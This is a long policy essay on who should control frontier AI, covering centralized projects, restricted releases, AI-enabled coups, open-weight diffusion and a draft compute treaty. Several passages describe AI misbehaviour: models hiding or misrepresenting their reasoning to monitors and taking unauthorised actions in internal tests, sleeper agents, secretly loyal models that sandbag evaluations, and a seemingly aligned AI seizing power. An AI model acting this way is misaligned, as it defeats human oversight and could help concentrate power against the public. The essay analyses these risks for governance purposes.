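A thief needs only one copy of a model, so one developer with poor security can undo the restraint of all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this almost a sufficient reason for a government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure government facilities and physical protection for data centres, which a government could provide more easily for one project than for ten.

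Forethought is less sure that one project would be safer. If the project were much larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more staff and buildings to protect, and its greater value would attract earlier and more serious attacks. A single project might therefore stop weaker thieves but not China, which would have the strongest motive to steal the model and some of the best means. Governments could also require several companies to meet the same high security standard.

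The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop a model that only one company controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a heavily safeguarded model sold to the general public. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. The government could not have stopped the models this way if Anthropic had published their weights.

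The government can stop a model, but it may not choose well. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the order gave outsiders no evidence to check.

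With fewer developers, there are also fewer outsiders who understand the technology well enough to notice misconduct. The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that monitors could make a close race more dangerous by publishing what they learn about each developer's capabilities. If monitors kept their findings confidential, the public would have to trust them.

### Proposals for a single project

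Aschenbrenner presents his government project mainly as a prediction. He expects Western companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors like Boeing, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The project would aim to beat authoritarian governments to superintelligence and use part of its lead to solve safety problems. It would then stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to threaten the world. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, because the situation could change every week. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses.

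Aschenbrenner also argues that leaving superintelligence to companies would concentrate power more dangerously. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the US government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American state in check, he writes, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Nobody tries to check the government's control of nuclear weapons by giving companies their own arsenals. His argument is probably the best reply to the view that any single project would be tyrannical, although some of the safeguards he relies on require people who can refuse orders, and AI might replace those people. He is not confident that a government project would be competent. He expected it to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In early December 2026, the leading companies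 were still separate.

Other writers want governments to build AGI together. Hausenloy and colleagues (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international facility for training models above a certain amount of compute. A global moratorium would ban such training everywhere else, and member states would monitor hardware to enforce it. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances, and has MAGIC distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. MAGIC needs every major power to join because it is meant to end the international race that Aschenbrenner's project is meant to win. If China or the United States stayed out, the members would have to stop that country by force or pressure, or race against it.

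Either project would be a single point of failure. If its leaders misjudged a danger, there might be no other developer who knew enough to correct them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes checks inside the project to compensate. The project would have to stop at risk thresholds it had defined in advance, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, it would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models, and whistleblowers would have extra protection. Such checks could catch many errors, but they would be weakest in an emergency, when a government that believed it was about to lose the race would be tempted to override them.

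*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes much less centralization. Its nonproliferation plan aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments try to do with weapons of mass destruction. States would track advanced AI chips as they track fissile material, using shipment records, inventories and location features built into the chips. They would also protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for known pathogens. Several countries and companies could still build frontier AI under this plan, so no single one would control the technology, but the plan would do little to stop them from racing. The strategy relies on deterrence to restrain the superpowers.

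### Restricted release in 2026

Developers have so far applied the idea mostly by limiting who can use a model. Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, was the first large trial. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and set a price of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

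By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, all of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities eventually. If those expectations were right, the restriction gave defenders a head start, which is much easier to justify than a permanent monopoly. But each stronger model can give its developer a reason to restrict access again.

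After the June order, the government had a say in who got access. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders but left Fable 5 under restriction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The approval covered more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Investors and executives who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One of them, Zynga founder Mark Pincus, supported regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

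By autumn, both leading companies were restricting particular abilities more than whole models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models, which by October included a newer version of Fable, block most cybersecurity work. Professionals who pass its checks get models with fewer blocks. In late November, Anthropic also offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most people lose little under such a scheme as long as the blocks work, but the companies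 still decide whom to trust.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Companies could also keep their best models entirely to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, which the company said was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to sell.

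Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills want to treat all future frontier models this way. Restricting access would keep criminals from misusing the models, unless someone stole them. The public could still get some of the benefits, because companies could offer products based on the models for business, science and mathematics.

But many of the dangers would remain inside the company even if it kept its model internal. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Fortune reported that models in internal testing at both companies had already taken unauthorised actions in the real world. Some insiders therefore want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put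 profit before safety, and keeping a model internal leaves those executives in charge of it. It also doesn't end the race, because a company can use its best unreleased model to help build the next one while its rivals and the public have little idea how far ahead it is.

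## How restricting AI to a few can give them unchecked power

Keeping the strongest AI models to themselves doesn't by itself let executives rule anyone, because rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

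Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by surpassing top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and by controlling robots. If AI this capable ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030, working day and night. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. A ruler with enough of this labour could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

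A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group might get AI to do what people would refuse to do: it could use AI that openly obeys one leader, use AI with hidden loyalties, or have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### AI that obeys one leader

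A head of state may be able to secure the loyalty of military robots openly. Suppose that during a crisis with a rival power, an army hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots would then obey an illegal order to seize parliament.

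A common safeguard against misalignment is to make AI defer to people instead of acting on its own judgment, but this makes a coup easier. Armies also want AI to defer, and existing military AI follows instructions while human operators check that the instructions are legal. Without those operators, an AI that always defers will carry out a coup if ordered to. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. That requires trusting the AI's understanding of the law, which is hard when the AI might be misaligned. A leader with a good AI adviser might also find a justification that the system accepts.

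Other safeguards avoid this conflict. A government could ensure that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup, and could buy its systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers also helps against misalignment, since a flaw in one company's AI would be less likely to affect the whole army.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. The person most likely to create one is the head of an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next, and eventually the company would sell secretly loyal systems to the army.

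Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and inserting it into a prominent model would have taken a lot of work by people who might have revealed it. Automated AI research would remove the need for those people. Auditors might also miss a model's hidden loyalty if their own AI were weaker than the company's, or if the company withheld its training data.

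Security against theft can make this problem worse by reducing the number of people who see how a company trains its models. A monopoly can too, since the only organisation able to vet the army's AI might be the one that built it. Audits of training data and code would help, as would AI research systems that refuse to insert secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also want security that holds against senior executives, because a company that is very good at keeping out Chinese spies could still let its chief executive retrain a model with nobody watching.

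### Exclusive access

The third path starts most directly from a safety restriction:

1. A developer builds a model that is dangerously good at hacking or designing weapons, and keeps it internal.
2. For the same reason, the developer limits which employees can use it. Senior executives demand full access for themselves, perhaps on grounds of productivity, and officials demand it on grounds of national security.
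3. The model takes over AI research. The researchers no longer need access, and the gap between the internal model and public ones grows faster.
4. The leaders conceal how far ahead they are. A secretly loyal model could help by deliberately doing badly on tests.
5. The few people who still have access use the model to hack military systems, to build weapons without workers who might report them, or to plan a more ordinary political takeover.

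The first two steps are mostly sensible precautions, and Anthropic took the first one in 2026 with Mythos Preview. The last step is speculative, and Davidson and colleagues illustrate it with invented stories. In one, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030 to protect national security. Its director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

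Developers could make this less likely without publishing dangerous models. They could share the models with several independent organisations, and disclose what their internal models can do and how they use their compute. Project Glasswing did some of this by eventually giving about 200 organisations access to the restricted model, although Anthropic chose them. Davidson and colleagues think such measures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them starts early. They admit that a powerful leader might first remove many of the safeguards, but think one person could not remove others, such as government oversight of a company.

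### One Western project or several

All three paths are easier if there is only one developer. Hadshar and Davidson examined this in Forethought's research note on a single Western AGI project.

They expect a merger to concentrate power in three ways. It would remove the rivals who have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would probably also leave the rest of the world with worse AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, while a monopoly could hold its best ones back. And it would make the project and the US government less independent of each other, because the president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

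Good design could reduce these effects. The project could only train base models and test their safety, while private companies adapted the models and competed to sell them. The law could restrict the project's lobbying and media investments. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these measures would be enough. A company in a competitive market has to sell its models to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because of a policy, which it could abandon once it was powerful enough.

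The effects on racing are harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Overall, Hadshar and Davidson expect racing between the two countries to intensify. They think regulation could prevent much of the racing between Western companies even without a merger. They can't say whether a merger would make theft less likely overall.

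Their best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad", because of the concentration of power. They hold this view loosely, and list several ways they could be wrong:

- Perhaps a government can secure one project properly but not several.
- Regulation might fail to restrain racing between Western companies.
- China might lack the chips to respond.
- Someone might design a single project with checks that last.
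- Hadshar and Davidson may be underestimating misalignment. They put the chance of catastrophe from it below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.

The last of these could matter a lot. If a single project removed a fixed share of the risk from misalignment, someone who put that risk at 50% would expect at least five times as much benefit.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who support a well-designed merger because they think some kind of merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer can still make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and governments can work with private companies through contracts. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also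 make the company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Selling the weights would limit the leader's advantage, but it would also give thieves more places to steal a powerful model from.

Hadshar and Davidson think that whether there is one project or several matters less than whether either arrangement is done well or badly.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

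If one project got far enough ahead, it might end up governing more than its own country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how this could happen:

1. The first project to build AGI works out how to align it, and has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve changes to the AI's rules.
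2. The AGI improves itself and quickly becomes superintelligent.
3. The project can now automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless others act quickly, the project decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, but nobody could make it do so.

The argument depends on the second step. If AI improves slowly, or the project relies on outside suppliers, rivals have time to catch up or intervene. The note treats a large, fast jump as fairly likely, but also discusses a future in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope well.

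Solving alignment doesn't solve the problem of concentrated power and may make it worse. Alignment methods make an AI pursue whatever aims its trainers choose. Unreliable AI is some protection against dictators, because nobody sensible would stage a coup with an obviously misaligned AI that might turn on them. Reliable AI removes that protection. The worst case may be an AI that only seems aligned. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup using such an AI could succeed, and the AI could then take power from the people who had used it.

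A written constitution for the AI would help only if the AI's commanders couldn't rewrite it. To avoid this problem, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI follow the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, but the programmers would still have had to agree to build it that way.

According to the note, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts out far stronger and can watch it and take it over. Foreign governments could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A group of allied countries would be harder to restrain, since it might control the entire chip supply chain.

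Despite this, the note tentatively prefers a project run by several democracies. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders, whereas a group of governments could resist if one member became authoritarian. The note argues against including every country on equal terms, partly because the US would be unlikely to agree. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Members would have fixed shares of the vote, because a country might otherwise use AI and artificial wombs to multiply its population and gain control. These rules would make it harder for one member to take over the project, but people in non-member countries would have to trust a coalition they couldn't vote out.

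### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 gave some evidence about whether having few developers makes it easier for a government to control AI or for a company to refuse the government's demands. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

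*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his department "had many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

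In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain label under a different law. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.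 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic could therefore refuse, though refusing had consequences. But its refusal didn't keep AI from the Pentagon for long. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo.

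The unilateralist's curse applies here too. A government needs only one willing developer, so a company's refusal is less likely to stop it when there are more developers. If each developer independently has a 50% chance of refusing some use, the chance that all of them refuse is 50% with one developer, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five.

A sole developer would have more leverage, but the government would also have much more reason to take it over. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". If there had been no substitute for Claude, Hegseth might well have carried out his threat to compel Anthropic. Competition probably made it safer for Anthropic to refuse, but it also made the refusal matter less.

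Some people think a company shouldn't have this kind of leverage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company can decline the government's business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. The objection is serious because a company that could switch off an army's AI would itself have dangerous power. But Anthropic had much less power. Lin found that it couldn't see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model, and that its two restrictions were purely contractual.

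Thayer's argument also relies on the law to restrain officials, and the three paths to a coup are ways of escaping it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write limits against coups into both their models and their government contracts, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. The Pentagon has now adopted the second recommendation, but it punished Anthropic for something similar to the first. Using several suppliers protects the army against one supplier's hidden loyalties, but it also lets officials replace any supplier that refuses a request.

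People inside the companies can still object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees' objections carry some weight because the companies need their labor, but that may change as AI takes over more of their work.

### If nobody restricts access

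Supporters of restriction reply that power won't necessarily stay dispersed if everyone has access. A misaligned AI might seize it, or the first person willing to misuse a powerful model might. Anyone with a copy could try the same final step as someone with exclusive access, such as hacking an army's robots, and would face less scrutiny than a chief executive or a president. If defenders were slow to fix their systems, the most ruthless user would have an advantage.

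Racing can also make coups more likely. As Forethought's note on a single project points out, preventing them takes time and investment, just as preventing misalignment does. Companies in a close race may skip the audits that would find a hidden loyalty, and armies may deploy robots before anyone has decided whose orders come first. A restriction that slowed the race could therefore reduce the risk of both coups and misalignment, if it didn't leave one group far ahead.

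Davidson and colleagues accept part of this reply. They want strong security to stop unauthorised people from accessing models that lack safeguards, and they advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Senior officials and AI executives would be best placed to judge whether centralizing is necessary, and some of them would expect to run the centralized project.

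## The case for spreading capability and strengthening defences

Supporters of diffusion would rather not depend on those officials and executives. They want many companies, governments and researchers to have capable AI, so that none of them can dominate the rest, and they want society to become much harder to attack. OpenAI's founders hoped in 2015 that wide access alone would achieve most of this. More recent writers put at least as much weight on defence, because it helps against both dangers. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from criminals and from an executive with exclusive access to a hacking model.

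### Why supporters prefer resilience to restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people keeping control of important decisions. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the resulting harm. They reject nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

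They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce because the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also create single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same few models, one flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights. And only researchers inside a few companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

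Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds a political argument in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or somebody to offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralize AI but neglect defence, because their approach could still lead to dictatorship.

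Wide access also lets more people look for mistakes. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski writes that "Safety is error correction" and that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions. He takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't want unlimited openness. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, with enough computing power and access to the best models that top researchers wouldn't have to join a closed company. Konwinski concedes that the commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Its researchers could scrutinise those companies' work and find safety methods they had overlooked, but it would do little to limit their power, and it would need their cooperation, or a law, to get access to their best models.

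Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. They think open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, though, once people had downloaded the weights.

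This position depends on defence keeping pace with attack when both sides have similar AI. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, every additional user adds to the danger, and with many users, at least one is likely to be reckless (the unilateralist's curse).

### How far open models trail the frontier

Defenders also need time to prepare, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why they won't have long. Although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A gaming computer can often do what required a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned enough land,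 because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the period before a new ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, build the newest AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports short delays in releasing models because they lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to keep an ability scarce forever.

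By late 2026 the buffer was a few months long. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models are further behind at hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.3's predecessor and another Chinese model, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to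 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers trained their models on material that resembles the public tests.

A company that withholds a model therefore probably delays wide access to similar abilities by three to ten months. To delay it for longer, governments would also have to stop the developers of open models. An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

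These figures indicate how long a restriction holds back criminals, but they understate the top companies' lead over everyone else because they leave out unreleased models. Open models three months behind the public frontier could be much further behind a company's best internal system, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee a balance of power.

GLM-5.3 was the first real test of an adaptation buffer. Z.ai announced the model in mid-August, four months after Anthropic began restricting Mythos Preview. It delayed publishing the weights by only two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In a comparison reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and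 the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They nevertheless acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

Z.ai itself argued for diffusion. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach small security teams and open-source developers, rather than stay with a few holders of closed models. A regional hospital that was not among Anthropic's partners can now use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its systems, but so can anyone who wants to attack the hospital.

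### Software, where defenders can patch

Software is the easier of the two cases for defenders, because once a developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, no attacker can use it against them. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that free tools have been finding flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Fuzzers, for example, bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had more access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, as when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

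A fix protects nobody until users install it, and meanwhile attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its fixes before it ships them to users. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information public at the time. It broke into all six, for about $1,000 each. Once a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer.

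Setting up the experiment cost much more. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total and about the same on Google's Chrome, which the model failed to break into. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. They don't say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, but their results suggest that a programme like Project Glasswing also gives attackers thousands of fixes to study.

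By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is limited, because a month is short and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Organisations that install fixes within days seem able to keep pace with attackers, but a hospital that takes months is much less likely to.

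### Pathogens, where one success may suffice

A successful attack on software usually harms some of the users before developers send out a fix. People can't be protected from a contagious pathogen with a similar update, and it could spread to everyone. Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts to release such a pathogen, and a hundred groups each try once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

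Narayanan and Kapoor respond that information about biological weapons is already online, so AI adds little to the risk. This is less convincing if a model can also guide a novice through the practical work. Toner cites OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Open models make such help harder to stop. As the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out, once an attacker runs a model on local hardware, nobody else can detect the misuse or enforce safeguards.

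A better reply from Kapoor and Narayanan is that an attacker needs much more than information. Making a weapon also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each step. They could track dangerous materials, require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Such measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

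Defences can still prevent a pandemic after someone has released a pathogen. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions together prevent more than two-thirds of those infections, so no single precaution has to prevent that many. Buterin imagines an outbreak in which air filters already remove much of the virus from indoor air and pocket devices detect what remains. The outbreak then dies out because 60% of people wear masks when their devices beep and stay at home when they test positive.

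Buterin sets this story in 2042. Installing filters and detectors everywhere could take many years, while the adaptation buffer is currently a few months. He says the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing was that superintelligence may arrive too soon for such defences. He suggests making owners liable for damage done with their hacked equipment, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, although he is a leading advocate of decentralization, he would give the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week, and the approval would cover either every chip or none.

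### Whether policing the inputs would take more power

Supporters of restriction object that defending against every AI-enabled threat could require more intrusive power than restricting AI. Advanced AI might design many kinds of cheap weapon, and a defence against one may not work against the next. One much-discussed possibility is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Without a defence, governments would have to control what people need to make the weapon, which might mean monitoring every laboratory and every order of genetic material, and searching for hidden laboratories. Training frontier AI, by contrast, currently takes huge computing clusters, which are few and easy to spot. A state able to police every laboratory could probably restrict AI with less effort and less intrusion into people's lives.

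This worry has a precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism following the invention of dynamite led the US government to expand its surveillance. If wide access to AI led to a major attack, frightened voters might likewise accept the unchecked power that supporters of diffusion want to avoid.

Supporters of this approach reply that restricting AI becomes more intrusive over time. Large clusters are easy to monitor, but monitoring them works only while dangerous abilities require them. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Governments would then have to choose between policing laboratories and policing laptops, which are far more numerous. Controls on materials also affect fewer people than limits on a general-purpose tool. An official who screens DNA orders could abuse the position, but couldn't use it to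 replace an army, as someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might.

This reply works best for weapons that need scarce ingredients. If AI also made the ingredients easy to produce, governments might have to police both the AI and the laboratories. The reply also covers only misuse. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems more capable than humans, and she doubts that adaptation would be enough even against misuse if progress is very fast.

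The two sides may be closer than they sound. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, a position similar to her own. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that building that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the US government is bad at. Restricting a model takes much less effort, as the June order against Fable 5 showed.

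## The case for slowing or stopping everyone at once

A government may find it easy to restrict a model, but the company that built the model still has it. People who want to slow or stop AI development everywhere think that doing so would avoid this problem. If nobody is allowed to build a more capable system, they argue, there won't be one for criminals to misuse or for an executive or president to have exclusive access to.

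A halt works only if it binds everyone and begins before anyone has the dangerous capability. The second condition has become harder to meet, because a ban on further training would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with their unreleased models unless it also limited the use of those models. A halt would also need an enforcer strong enough to stop the world's most powerful companies and countries.

### What the draft treaty would ban

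In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but their treaty is much closer to Hibbard's plan for inspecting powerful chips than to Yudkowsky's early opposition to regulation.

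Scher and colleagues worry mainly about misalignment. They think developers are not on track to solve it before building superintelligence, and that licensing won't help because regulators don't know how to make such a system safe either. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

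- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers would need no approval.

The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at R1's scale. A data-centre chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach the upper limit, but a thousand of them could reach it in 12 days. A single chip could reach the lower limit in about four months, so enforcing that limit would mean monitoring facilities much smaller than the leading companies' data centres.

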